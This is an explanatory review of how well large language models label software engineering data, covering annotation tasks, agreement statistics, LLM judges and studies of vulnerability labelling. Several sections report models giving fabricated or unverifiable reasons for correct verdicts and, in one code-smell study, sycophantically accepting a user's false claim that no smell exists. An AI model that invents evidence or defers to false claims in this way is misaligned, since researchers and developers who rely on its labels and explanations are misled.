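# Hallucination, overconfidence and failure on unfamiliar inputs when LLMs label software engineering data

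## What is a labelling task in software engineering, and how does an LLM do it?

Software engineering researchers study how people build and maintain programs, and much of their evidence consists of labels. In a labelling task, also called annotation, a labeller examines one software artefact, such as a function, a bug report or a commit (a recorded change to the code), and assigns it a value from a fixed set, such as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Researchers count these labels and use them to train and evaluate tools. People used to do the labelling, but researchers increasingly use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text and code that generates a reply to a written request. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, found 42 studies that used LLMs to assess software artefacts: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight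 months of 2025.

*From Brittle to Robust* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2026) names three problems with using LLMs to label software engineering data: hallucinated outputs, unjustified confidence in wrong answers, and brittleness on unfamiliar inputs. How each problem affects a label depends on how the labelling works.

### Four typical tasks

In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) gave six LLMs ten labelling tasks that people had already done for earlier studies. Some of the labelling involved rating code summaries, which are short descriptions of what a function does. The labeller read a function and its summary, then rated their agreement with statements about the summary, such as that it is accurate, by choosing one of four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

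Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and report possible defects. Many of these warnings are false alarms, and developers who get too many false alarms start to ignore all the warnings, so someone has to sort out the ones worth acting on. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) ran two of these tools on two collections of Java code, and each of the four runs produced more than 80,000 warnings.

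Security researchers label functions as vulnerable or not. To build most large datasets of this kind, people take a commit that repaired a known flaw and mark the functions it changed as vulnerable. This takes less work than reading each function, but it is crude because a repair can also touch callers, tests and unrelated code, as Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *VulValidate*.

Issue reports, in which users describe bugs or ask for features, need labels so that maintainers can find and plan the work. *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which fewer than half of 10 million reports on GitHub had any label. The paper's own trial shows why the set of labels has to be fixed in advance. Without a list to choose from, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B produced 8,020 different labels for 13,210 reports, and it used about 62% of those labels only once.

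### What human labels cost

These jobs require people who can read code, and usually more than one person labels each item so that the labels don't just reflect one person's habits. Ahmed and colleagues reused ratings of 420 summaries, each with at least three ratings from programmers paid $60 an hour. Security labelling takes longer. According to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a team of four professional researchers spent 600 person-hours labelling the Devign vulnerability dataset. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that just marking the vulnerable lines in a benchmark set of commits took about 80 hours.

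Paying more does not fully solve the problem, since experts are scarce and get tired. Senthilkumar and Menzies report that panels estimating the effort of software projects completed 13.3 examples an hour, and that people ranking complex management options made at most 15 to 20 judgments an hour. The industrial experts they had worked with could rarely spare more than three hours a week, and longer sessions made the labels worse.

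At $60 an hour and 15 judgments an hour, one human judgment costs $4. Deshapriya and colleagues paid just under one cent per warning for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. The human hourly rate and labelling speed come from different tasks, so the ratio of about 400 to 1 is only a rough guide, but a price difference that large makes LLMs attractive to researchers who need labels.

### One warning, from prompt to score

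In one sample input from *Beyond Benchmarks*, the static analysis tool PMD flagged a public Java method called `run` with the message "Public method and constructor comments are required". A script cuts the program down to the lines that matter for this kind of warning. The prompt contains those lines, with the flagged one marked, along with PMD's message and the rule behind it. The researchers had edited some rules to match published coding standards. The rule in this example requires comments on public, non-static methods but exempts most other code.

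The instructions allow two labels. The model should answer TRUE_POSITIVE if the reported problem exists in the code and breaks the coding standard, and nothing around it makes it harmless. It should answer FALSE_POSITIVE if any of those conditions fails, or if the excerpt lacks necessary context that the model cannot infer. Because there is no "don't know" label, a warning dismissed for lack of information gets the same label as one dismissed on evidence.

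Unlike this prompt, many include solved examples, a technique researchers call few-shot prompting. Ahmed and colleagues first tried prompts without examples, but the resulting labels did not agree well enough with people's. They then put three or four labelled items before the new one, picking one at random for each possible label. For the `run` warning, the examples might be an uncommented private method labelled FALSE_POSITIVE and an uncommented public one labelled TRUE_POSITIVE.

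The model returns a short structured record containing a verdict, a confidence between 0.5 and 1, a justification of one or two sentences, and a note on missing context. In an invented example for this warning, the verdict is TRUE_POSITIVE, the confidence is 0.9, and the justification is that `run` is public, non-static and has no comment. A script converts the verdict to 0 for a genuine warning or 1 for a false alarm. Scoring uses only this number, which counts as correct if it matches the reference label, the label that the researchers treat as right.

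For this one rule, o4-mini matched the reference label on 101 of 105 warnings in code snippets from the question site Stack Overflow, and on 41 of 52 warnings in the source code of Apache Tomcat, a web server.

Small changes in the labelling process can alter the result. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, mention that replacing "bug fix" with "defect repair" in the prompt can change the output. They treat the LLM as a measuring instrument and ask researchers to publish the full prompt, model version and settings along with the labels.

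### Where reference labels come from

Some reference labels record human opinion. In the data that Ahmed and colleagues used, three programmers rated the accuracy of a machine-written summary of a method, and they answered "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". GPT-4 also answered "agree". No experiment could show which rating was right. Even when all the raters agree, the label may be wrong. All three raters and GPT-4 strongly agreed with another method's summary, "checks if the plugin contains the given plugin name", although the code searches a registry of plugins for one with that name.

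Other reference labels record a consensus that people reached through discussion. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang and colleagues (2022) collected 1,357 "closed" warnings, meaning warnings that had disappeared from later versions of the code. Earlier work had assumed that closed warnings were real problems that someone had fixed, and that "open" warnings, which remained in later versions, were false alarms. Two researchers judged each closed warning separately and then discussed their differences.

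One of those warnings advised against the expression `new Long`, which has a more efficient alternative. The expression was gone from the later version, but only because the developers had rewritten the whole fragment for a different purpose. The researchers labelled cases like this "unknown", so a consensus label may mean that the evidence is insufficient to decide. They considered 49% of the warnings worth acting on and 13% false alarms, and left 38% as unknown.

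A reference label can also rest on a testable fact. Zhang and Chen tested functions marked vulnerable in three widely used datasets. Their system, run by an LLM agent, rebuilds the old program, searches for an input that triggers the flaw, and replays that input on the repaired version. Of 35,849 functions, the runs confirmed 57.2% as vulnerable and led to corrected labels for 19.0%. Nearly all the rest stayed undecided, because a failed search may have missed the right input and so does not prove that a function is safe.

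Showing that a defect cannot occur takes program analysis. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, dismiss a warning only when an analyser that tracks all the values a variable could take has ruled the error out. They start from a bug in an Android audio driver that both an LLM-based filter and manual review had overlooked. The driver checks that a 64-bit integer is at most 16, truncates it to 32 bits on the next line, and then uses the result to limit how far a loop writes into an array with 16 slots. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but truncation turns it into 17, which lets the loop write past the end of the array.

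The analyser examines a small program that an LLM has built around the suspect code, so its result applies to the real driver only if that program covers every dangerous input.

### The three failures in labelling terms

*Hallucination* is an output or a stated reason that the artefact does not support. For example, a model might mark a null-pointer warning as a false alarm because "line 12 checks for null" when line 12 contains no such check. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the model's reason with the code in the prompt. Checking the label alone is not enough, because the label may be correct by luck if some other line makes the pointer safe. A label can also be wrong when the model cites real code. The check in the audio driver exists, so a reviewer looking only for invented lines would have found nothing wrong.

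*Overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds the share of labels that are correct. The confidence may be a number that the model writes in its reply, as in the prompt above, or a probability that researchers compute from the model's output, as Ahmed and colleagues did with GPT-4. If a model gives each of 200 labels a confidence of 0.95 and 150 are correct, the share correct is 0.75 and the confidence is too high by 0.20. A single wrong label at 0.95 does not show overconfidence, because a model whose confidence matched its accuracy would still get one in twenty such labels wrong on average. Researchers therefore need many items with both a confidence and a reference label to detect overconfidence, and they use calibration measures to summarise the results.

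*Failure on unfamiliar inputs* means worse labels on out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the data used to train or validate the model. In an invented example, a model matches the reference on 90% of warnings from popular open-source Java projects and on 65% of warnings from one company's private code in a rare language. The drop alone does not show that unfamiliarity caused it. A researcher also needs evidence that the private code is unlike the training data, which is hard to get because the makers of proprietary models do not disclose what they trained on. The private warnings might also just be harder for everyone, so it would help to know how well people label both sets.

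### Agreement beyond chance

When nobody can run a test to settle the label, researchers usually fall back on agreement. Human-model agreement compares a model's labels with a person's, and model-model agreement compares the labels of two models. A raw percentage flatters both, because even two labellers who guessed would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take 100 warnings that a person and a model have each labelled "open" or "closed":

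| | Model: open | Model: closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: open** | 40 | 10 |
| **Person: closed** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 warnings, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each of them used "open" for half of the warnings and "closed" for the other half. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have picked "open" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both "closed" with the same probability, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was available above chance:

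κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people classified 88 research papers in two ways. They agreed on 65.9% of papers when choosing among 22 research problems and on 86.4% when classifying what the paper calls "research posture", but the kappas were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 9% in the first exercise and 57% in the second. The correction is even larger when one label is much more common than the others. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, two of the researchers checked 115 warnings and disagreed on only three, yet kappa was 0.65, which implies chance agreement of about 92%. They resolved the three cases by discussion and then reviewed the labels in all four datasets.

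Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It compares the disagreement among all pairs of ratings on the same item with the disagreement expected by chance. An item counts if it has at least two ratings, so raters who skipped some items can still be included.

Researchers now use kappa and alpha to decide whether a model may label alone, although agreement with people does not make a label correct. For *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), two people labelled 200 comments that automated reviewers had left on proposed code changes, and a third person resolved their disagreements. Compared with the human labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached kappas of 0.86 to 1.0 on three sets of categories and alphas of 0.87 to 0.95 on three ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers then had it label the remaining 7,132 comments.

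## Where does the claim of three failures come from, and what was measured?

Senthilkumar and Menzies list the three failures together in their introduction and present them as findings of Ahmed and colleagues. They also say Ahmed and colleagues warned that high agreement, among labellers or between a person and a model, does not reliably indicate correct labels. Most of this does not match the cited study. Ahmed and colleagues measured how well labellers agreed and used a model's confidence to choose which labels to accept. They did not measure hallucination or compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

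### The attribution against the source

| What Senthilkumar and Menzies attribute to the study | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated outputs | No measurement |
| Unjustified confidence in wrong answers | The probability a model gave its own label; some labels were wrong even among the most confident tenth |
| Brittleness on unfamiliar inputs | No measurement; agreement was very low on one task, but nothing established that its inputs were unfamiliar |
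| Agreement is no proxy for correctness | Agreement with human ratings, with no separate check of whether those ratings were right |

The second row comes closest to a match. The data contain confident errors, but a model can make some confident errors without being overconfident, as the 0.95 confidence example in the previous section showed. The warning in the last row is reasonable, but this experiment could not have tested it. Testing it would require labels known to be right by some means other than human opinion, and the study scored its models against human ratings.

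Senthilkumar and Menzies also attribute to the study a quotation that begins "We do not claim that LLMs can universally replace human annotators". The sentence is not in the August 2024 preprint, its February 2025 revision, or the abstract of the version that Ahmed and colleagues published at the Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) in April 2025. It could still be in the body of the conference version, which may differ from the preprints.

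The paper also gets two smaller details wrong. Its introduction gives the number of labelling tasks as five, which is the number of datasets. A later section gives the correct number, ten, but names "non-functional requirements" (demands on qualities such as speed or security) as an example of a task on which models agreed well with people. None of the ten tasks concerns such requirements.

The researchers nevertheless hold the position in the quoted sentence. Alistair Jones interviewed Christoph Treude, one of the study's four authors, for *Reducing human effort in rating software* (2025). Treude said that the aim was to reduce human effort, not replace it, and that readers sometimes take the study as an endorsement of full replacement, "which we explicitly caution against". He also made a point close to the disputed warning, that high agreement does not remove bias, because models may all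 err in the same direction, for instance by always giving higher quality scores.

Other papers cite the same study accurately. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the maturity of AI agents, reports the study's main results. The models' agreement with people approached the human level on some of the ten tasks and fell well below it on others, and agreement among models predicted agreement with people.

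### Ten tasks from five datasets

Ahmed and colleagues drew their ten tasks from five datasets in which several people had labelled the same items. This let them judge a model's agreement with people against how often people agreed with each other, since it would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree with two people who often disagree.

- Four tasks concern summaries of code. Raters judged whether a summary was accurate, adequate and concise, and how similar it was to another summary of the same code.
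- Three concern pairs of Java methods. Raters judged how similar the two methods were in their goals, their operations and their effects.
- One asks whether the name of a variable fits the value stored in it.
- One asks whether a sentence in a requirements document states a cause and its effect.
- One asks whether a change to the code fixed a static analysis warning.

All ten offer a fixed list of answers, and earlier researchers had already selected the items. Treude described this to Jones as "a narrow slice of annotation". The study did not cover open-ended coding, in which labellers invent the categories as they read, or test the effect of rewording the prompt.

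The six models included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and all of them are now at least two years old. The researchers gave them the few-shot prompts described earlier and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between two people, between a person and a model, and between two models.

Two of the tasks gave almost opposite results:

| Task | Human-human | Human-model | Model-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change fix the static analysis warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
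| Is the code summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

On static analysis warnings, people agreed well with each other, but the models agreed little with people or with one another. A labeller has to work out why a warning disappeared, and the reason may be unrelated to the warning, as with the `new Long` expression. Treude told Jones that the task requires examining code changes, the project's history and the meaning of the warning, and concluded that models lack the "situational awareness" for it. An alpha of 0.15 could result from poor reasoning by the models or from prompts that leave out the evidence. It is also weak evidence about static analysis work in general, since o4-mini did much better in *Beyond Benchmarks*, where it was asked a different question and given the relevant lines and the rule.

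The conciseness figures are harder to interpret. Agreement between a model and a person was 0.21, close to the 0.24 between two people, so by the study's criterion a model could replace one of the raters. But people barely agreed on which summaries were concise, so a similar level of agreement with them doesn't show that a model judges conciseness well. Agreement between models was 0.74. The models seem to share a standard that people do not, and the study had no way to decide whose standard was better.

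The number of "successful" tasks therefore depends on the test. In Jones, Treude counts seven of the ten tasks on which a model could safely replace one person. Senthilkumar and Menzies count six on which models reached "moderate to substantial" agreement with people. The first count compares a model with the human raters on the same task. The second uses the same threshold for every task, and even the human raters would not meet it on conciseness.

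### Deciding when a model may replace a rater

A researcher with a new labelling task does not know how well models agree with people on it, and finding out requires the human labels the researcher hoped to avoid paying for. Agreement between two models costs very little to measure, so Ahmed and colleagues tested whether it could predict agreement with people. Across tasks, they found a correlation of 0.65 between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people.

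They turned this into a two-step procedure. First, two capable models label the items independently. If their agreement exceeds 0.5, a model is a candidate to replace one human rater on that task; otherwise, people do all the labeling. Static analysis warnings fail this test, with an agreement of 0.12.

The evidence behind the first step is fairly thin. With ten independent tasks, a linear correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.91, so the true relation could be very strong or almost absent. These ten tasks are not independent, since four concern code summaries and three concern pairs of Java methods. A task can also pass the test without much agreement between models and people. On conciseness, the models' agreement was 0.74 with each other and 0.21 with the human raters. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*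 (2025) calls the 0.5 threshold too low and adds that models may agree on a wrong answer. It also recommends publishing how the ratings of each item are distributed, because a single agreement score can hide systematic disagreement.

The second step selects individual items. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a researcher can see the probability it gave the label it chose. Suppose GPT-4 gives "agree" a probability of 0.97 for one summary and 0.51 for another. The researcher would accept the first label and send the second summary to a person. This is a form of selective prediction, and it allows partial automation where replacing a human rater on every item would be too risky.

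How much human work an LLM could save depends on how many people would otherwise rate each item. Replacing one of three raters removes a third of the work, or at least 420 of the 1,260 ratings for the 420 code summaries. With 11 raters, as in the study of variable names, replacing one removes only 9%.

Ahmed and colleagues caution that high confidence does not guarantee a correct label. Even in the most confident tenth, some of the model's labels were wrong when compared with the human ratings, so a researcher who accepts that tenth without checking will include those errors.

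The other caution concerns replacing more than one person, which can inflate the agreement score. The conciseness figures show how. Treat the agreement of a three-member panel as the average over its three pairs, which is only approximately how alpha works:

| Panel | Pairs | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Three human-human | 0.24 |
| Two people, one model | One human-human, two human-model | 0.22 |
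| One person, two models | Two human-model, one model-model | 0.39 |
| Three models | Three model-model | 0.74 |

The score triples from the first row to the last, but no model gets closer to how humans judge conciseness. A reader who saw only the 0.74 might think the labels were unusually reliable.

### Scores for generated code and summaries

No one appears to have directly replicated the ten-task experiment with newer models. Later studies use different artefacts, scales and measures of agreement, so it is impossible to tell from their figures how much of any difference is due to better models. Their results still vary greatly between tasks.

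*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It tested LLMs as judges of other models' work in translating programs between languages, writing functions from descriptions, and summarising code. The judges included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, both from 2024, so the study is newer but doesn't cover current models. The researchers took 50 assignments of each kind and had three models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, respond to each one. Two people then scored all 450 responses from 1 to 5, and the average of their scores served as the reference.

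The table gives linear correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The "text-overlap metric" column covers older automatic measures, which score a response by how much of its wording matches a reference answer. The last column is calculated from the first and estimates how well a third person's scores would correlate with the raters' average if that person agreed with each rater as well as the raters agreed with each other.

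| Work being judged | Between the two people | Best LLM judge with their average | Best text-overlap metric with their average | Expected for a third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Code generation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Code summarisation | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues describe the first two results as near-human. That is fair for translation but generous for code generation, because the average of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone and therefore easier to match. The best judge of generated code falls 0.15 short of the fairer benchmark in the last column and barely beats a formula that counts overlapping text. On summaries, the best judge does much worse than the formula.

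Correlation is also a less strict measure than agreement. A judge that scored every response one point too high would correlate perfectly with the human scores without matching any of them. Treude warned about this kind of one-sided error.

An example from the study suggests what went wrong when GPT-4o scored summaries. A model was asked to summarise a Java method that picks out certain entries in a directory, and it wrote several paragraphs narrating the code step by step, down to the names of internal objects. The instructions had asked for the main function without extensive detail, and the two human raters gave the summary an average of 2.75. GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised its completeness. Wang and colleagues attribute such scores to a preference for long answers that earlier research had found in LLM judges.

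The judges built on large models also agreed with each other about summaries more than they agreed with people. Their rank correlations were 0.32 to 0.79 with one another and at most 0.25 with the human scores. This resembles the conciseness result in Ahmed and colleagues, but three of the four judging methods ran on GPT-4o, so part of the agreement comes from using the same model.

The poor result on summaries seems to conflict with Treude's statement to Jones that LLMs are well suited to assessing summary quality. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could have affected the results. Ahmed and colleagues put rated examples in the prompt, which might have shown the model how humans rate summaries, whereas the best-performing judges in Wang and colleagues received only the assignment, the response and the scoring criteria. The summaries also came from different sources, and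 many in the later study were long explanations like those LLMs tend to write. Finally, one study compared a model with individual raters, some of whom disagreed widely, while the other compared it with an average. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges could potentially replace human evaluation in certain tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, cites the same study as raising doubts about whether they can. Both readings are defensible, since the first is based on the translation results and the second on the variation between tasks.

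Wang and colleagues also asked judges which of two responses was better, then repeated the question with the order reversed. They report that the judges often changed their verdict, and *AgentStripes* repeats this, but the published figures conflict. G-Eval, a method that averages 20 answers from GPT-4o, reportedly kept its verdict on 17% of the translation pairs. A judge that changes its verdict can be right in at most one of the two orders, so G-Eval's accuracy could be at most 59% (the 17% plus half of the remaining 83%). The reported accuracy is 65%. The figures for two other methods on the same task conflict in the same way, so these numbers don't establish how large the order effect is.

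All of these comparisons are with human opinion, but code can sometimes be checked by running it. *AgentStripes* summarises a 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues in which LLM judges of code correctness agreed only weakly with test results. In the same study, LLM judges of code summaries agreed moderately with people, and both results depended strongly on the model used.

### Categories for papers and comments

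Agreement is often higher when a model sorts short texts into well-defined categories. The 2026 figures below are Cohen's kappa for research papers, with one value for each of the two human coders. For review comments, they are kappa for the three sets of categories and alpha for the three ratings.

| What the model labelled | Label | Human-model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | Problem studied (22 options) | 0.64 to 0.80 |
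| | Research posture (3 options) | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Automated review comments, in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* | Nature of the comment | 0.89 |
| | Type of comment | 0.86 |
| | Civility | 1.00 |
| | Relevance (1 to 10) | 0.94 |
| | Conciseness (1 to 10) | 0.95 |
| | Clarity (1 to 10) | 0.87 |

The first study, from November 2026, used a model to classify software engineering papers from their titles and abstracts. When classifying the problem each paper studied, the model agreed with each of the two human coders slightly or considerably more than they agreed with each other (kappa 0.62). The model did no better than the coders (kappa 0.68) on research posture, which is whether a paper applies AI, supports its use or questions it. In another sample of 350 papers coded by people, the model reached a kappa of 0.72.

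The researchers write that a model's ability to perform such tasks "does not make their labels ground truth", and they compare the model with each of the two human coders separately instead of merging the coders into a single reference. When the same model coded 150 survey answers a second time, it reproduced 147 of its own labels (kappa 0.98). The researchers present this as an optimistic estimate of the model's consistency, not as evidence that the labels are right.

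In the second study, GPT-5.1's alpha for the conciseness of review comments was 0.95, compared with the 0.21 that Ahmed and colleagues found for code summaries. Two years of progress can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because the studies rated different kinds of text and used different scales. The second study used a scale from 1 to 10, while the earlier one used four degrees of agreement with a statement. The second study's alpha also treats a 7 against an 8 as a small disagreement. Raters might also find it easier to agree on the conciseness of review comments. A fair test of progress would have GPT-5.1 rate the old summaries.

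Newer models also do poorly on some texts. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) describes a trial in which an LLM replaced one human coder. People first agreed on the names of the codes, and the model then received the same information as the coder it replaced. Later, the researchers also tried an easier version in which the model could see the other coders' comments. They expected both kinds of help to raise the model's kappa and accuracy. According to the paper's title, the models failed on security-specific comments.

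Ahmed and colleagues did not test prompt wording, but some later work has. *SWE-chat* (2026), which presents a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, compared 9 to 11 models on each labelling task, using two to four rewordings of the prompt and 100 items labelled by people. This design can at least show whether a good score depends on one particular wording.

### Does model agreement simply follow human agreement?

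The results may vary between tasks because some questions are vague, and models disagree with people wherever people disagree among themselves. Evidence from outside software engineering supports this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies, using 100 texts from each. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but one of the models had agreement scores with people between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people was between 0.29 and 0.44.

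Two of the software engineering results fit this pattern. Agreement on the conciseness of summaries was low for both people and models, and agreement on the topics of research papers was fairly high for both. Two other results do not fit. On static analysis warnings, agreement was 0.80 among people but only 0.15 between models and people. On the summaries that Wang and colleagues collected, the two people's ratings correlated at 0.74, while the best model judge reached 0.26. In both cases, people applied a consistent standard that the models did not. High human agreement on a task is not enough to predict that a model will do well, so a researcher still has to compare the model's labels with some human labels from the same task.

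## How often do LLM labels rest on invented evidence?

Comparing a model's labels with human labels shows how often they match, but it doesn't test the reasons the model gives. Two studies of vulnerability labels examined those reasons. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports fabricated or unverifiable claims in about 60% of correct verdicts. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a rate of fabrication alone, since the first also counts causally wrong reasoning and the second also counts claims that couldn't be verified.

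### Four kinds of hallucination

The easiest kind of hallucination to detect is an answer outside the permitted labels, such as "possibly vulnerable" when the prompt allows only "vulnerable" and "safe". A script can reject it without looking at the code. Johnston and colleagues give this risk as a reason not to put all 275 of their issue labels in one prompt. They show the model only the labels of similar earlier reports, but do not count how often it answers with a label not on the list.

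The vulnerability studies count unusable answers, which is close to counting invented evidence but not the same. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), the share of answers without a verdict was at most 3.2% for ten of the eleven model configurations and 6.5% for the eleventh, Kimi K2.6. Hu and colleagues asked six models to fill in a structured record. Five produced a readable one at least 97% of the time, while Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model, failed to do so 25% of the time.

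Another kind is a false statement about the artefact, such as the earlier example's claim about a null check on line 12. This may make the label wrong.

An LLM can give an invented reason for a correct label. Lu and colleagues describe a C function that reads past the end of a buffer through a faulty call to `strncpy`, which copies text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function as vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would fix the wrong line.

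The last kind starts with a false claim in the prompt, which the model accepts. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked two small open models to find code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method. One prompt stated that the code had passed a static analysis tool with no warnings, so the smell was "definitely absent". With this prompt, the models found 0% to 18% of the smells, depending on the model and the type of smell. They found 35% to 63% with another prompt, which called the user's statement unverified and made them list evidence before deciding.

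These results probably overstate how far the false claim swayed the models, because the misleading prompt also told them to answer "none". A model that only followed that instruction would get the same score. The study also reports a "false alignment rate" of up to 100%, which it defines as the share of prompts on which the model wrongly agreed. But about 82% of the samples had no smell, so most "none" answers were right, and the rate can only get near 100% if it includes correct agreement.

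### Why accuracy scores miss wrong reasons

Scoring uses only the label, so Claude's answer about the `strncpy` function counts as correct. This is a particular problem with yes-or-no labels, because a model could identify any of many lines in a function as the flaw and still give the same label, "vulnerable".

The gap between correct labels and correct explanations can be large. Under the simpler of two prompts, Llama 3.1 8B labelled more than 80% of the vulnerable functions in Lu and colleagues' study as vulnerable, but it identified the actual cause in fewer than 10%.

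Some of this comes from models that flag almost everything. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would find every flaw in a test set, but it would label only half of the functions correctly if the set also included the repaired version of each one. Hu and colleagues used such pairs in a manual audit of four models. The models labelled 46% to 60% of the functions correctly and called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs, according to the study's table (the figure in the text is "up to 80%").

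Even with pairs, a model can get both labels right for a bad reason. Someone has to judge the explanations to find out how often that happens.

### Wrong causes behind correct verdicts

Lu and colleagues used 114 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities of 26 types, each with the vulnerable code and its repaired version. Ten models labelled all 228 samples under two prompts, which gave 4,560 answers. Each answer had to contain a verdict and a root cause. Both prompts included surrounding code, such as the functions that call the one in question, and the second also named the type of flaw to look for. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even the newest date from 2025.

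GPT-5 wrote a reference explanation for each vulnerability from the official description, the fix and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the vulnerabilities, two researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's explanation, and they agreed with it every time. The other 14 had conflicting evidence, which people resolved by hand.

GPT-5 then judged whether the root cause each model gave matched the reference. An answer counted as a mismatch if it named the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential step, or gave only a generic explanation. An answer with an error in an intermediate step still counted as a match if it reached the right cause. The researchers also coded 400 of the answers by hand. Judged against that coding, 9% of GPT-5's "mismatch" ratings and 1.5% of its "match" ratings were wrong.

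Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a mismatched cause. The share was 34.6% with the simple prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw.

Most of these explanations do not seem to involve invented code. The researchers sorted all the mismatches, including those behind wrong verdicts, into 12 failure modes. Misreadings of the code and faulty logic were the most common. In a typical logical failure, the model collected evidence for a flaw but ignored a check elsewhere that ruled it out. Made-up variables and function calls were less frequent. All of these count as hallucination in the sense used here, so the 30.3% figure is higher than the rate of fabrication.

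On the other hand, the figure may understate how often the explanation is wrong when a model correctly says "vulnerable". Only 2,280 of the answers concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include at least 114 "not vulnerable" verdicts on repaired code, and probably many more. Repaired code no longer contains the flaw that the reference explanation describes, and the study's scoring scheme does not require the reasoning to be judged in those cases. If half of the correct verdicts were "vulnerable" and all 725 mismatches were among them, 61% of those "vulnerable" verdicts would have wrong explanations.

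Access to more code may help. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues let two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, look up other parts of the project. The agents scored 78% and 81% on a measure that combines finding flaws with explaining them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 70% when asked directly.

### Fabricated and unverifiable claims

Hu and colleagues report the 60% figure in their abstract and attribute it to their manual audit. Two security experts read explanations that four models had written for 64 pairs of C functions. Every pair involved a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

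The experts checked whether the verdict and the type of flaw were right, and whether any outside facts the model cited, such as the details of a known vulnerability, were true. They also looked for claims that the supplied code could not confirm. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 labeled one function safe because the operating system "always" calls it with a valid argument, which may be true but cannot be confirmed from the function itself.

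| Model | Answers with unverifiable claims | Answers citing outside facts | Cited facts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 2% | Too few to rate |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% | 0% | None cited |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22% | 0% | None cited |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 44% | 61% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the 60% figure. If each Sonnet 5 answer that cited outside facts contained one such claim, about 27% of its answers would include a false one (61% of 44%). Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives 61%, but only if no answer had both problems. The rate for each of the other three models could be at most 28%. These percentages also cover all answers, whereas the abstract refers to correct verdicts. The detailed results therefore support about 60% as an upper limit for one model, and a much lower rate for the rest.

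### Why 30% and 60% are not comparable

The same answer would sometimes be graded differently in the two studies. Suppose a model blames the right line but adds an unsupported remark about another function. Hu and colleagues would count the remark as a flaw, while Lu and colleagues would accept the explanation. If the model instead describes the code accurately but blames a harmless line, Lu and colleagues would reject the explanation, but Hu and colleagues might find no false claim in it.

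| | Lu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, manual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, up to 2025 | Four, mostly from 2026 |
| Code | 114 pairs, 26 types of flaw | 64 pairs, one type of flaw |
| Surrounding code | Callers, called functions, type definitions | Only an excerpt |
| Who judged | GPT-5, checked by people | Two security experts |
| What counts as flawed | The stated cause differs from the reference | A claim is false or the excerpt cannot confirm it |

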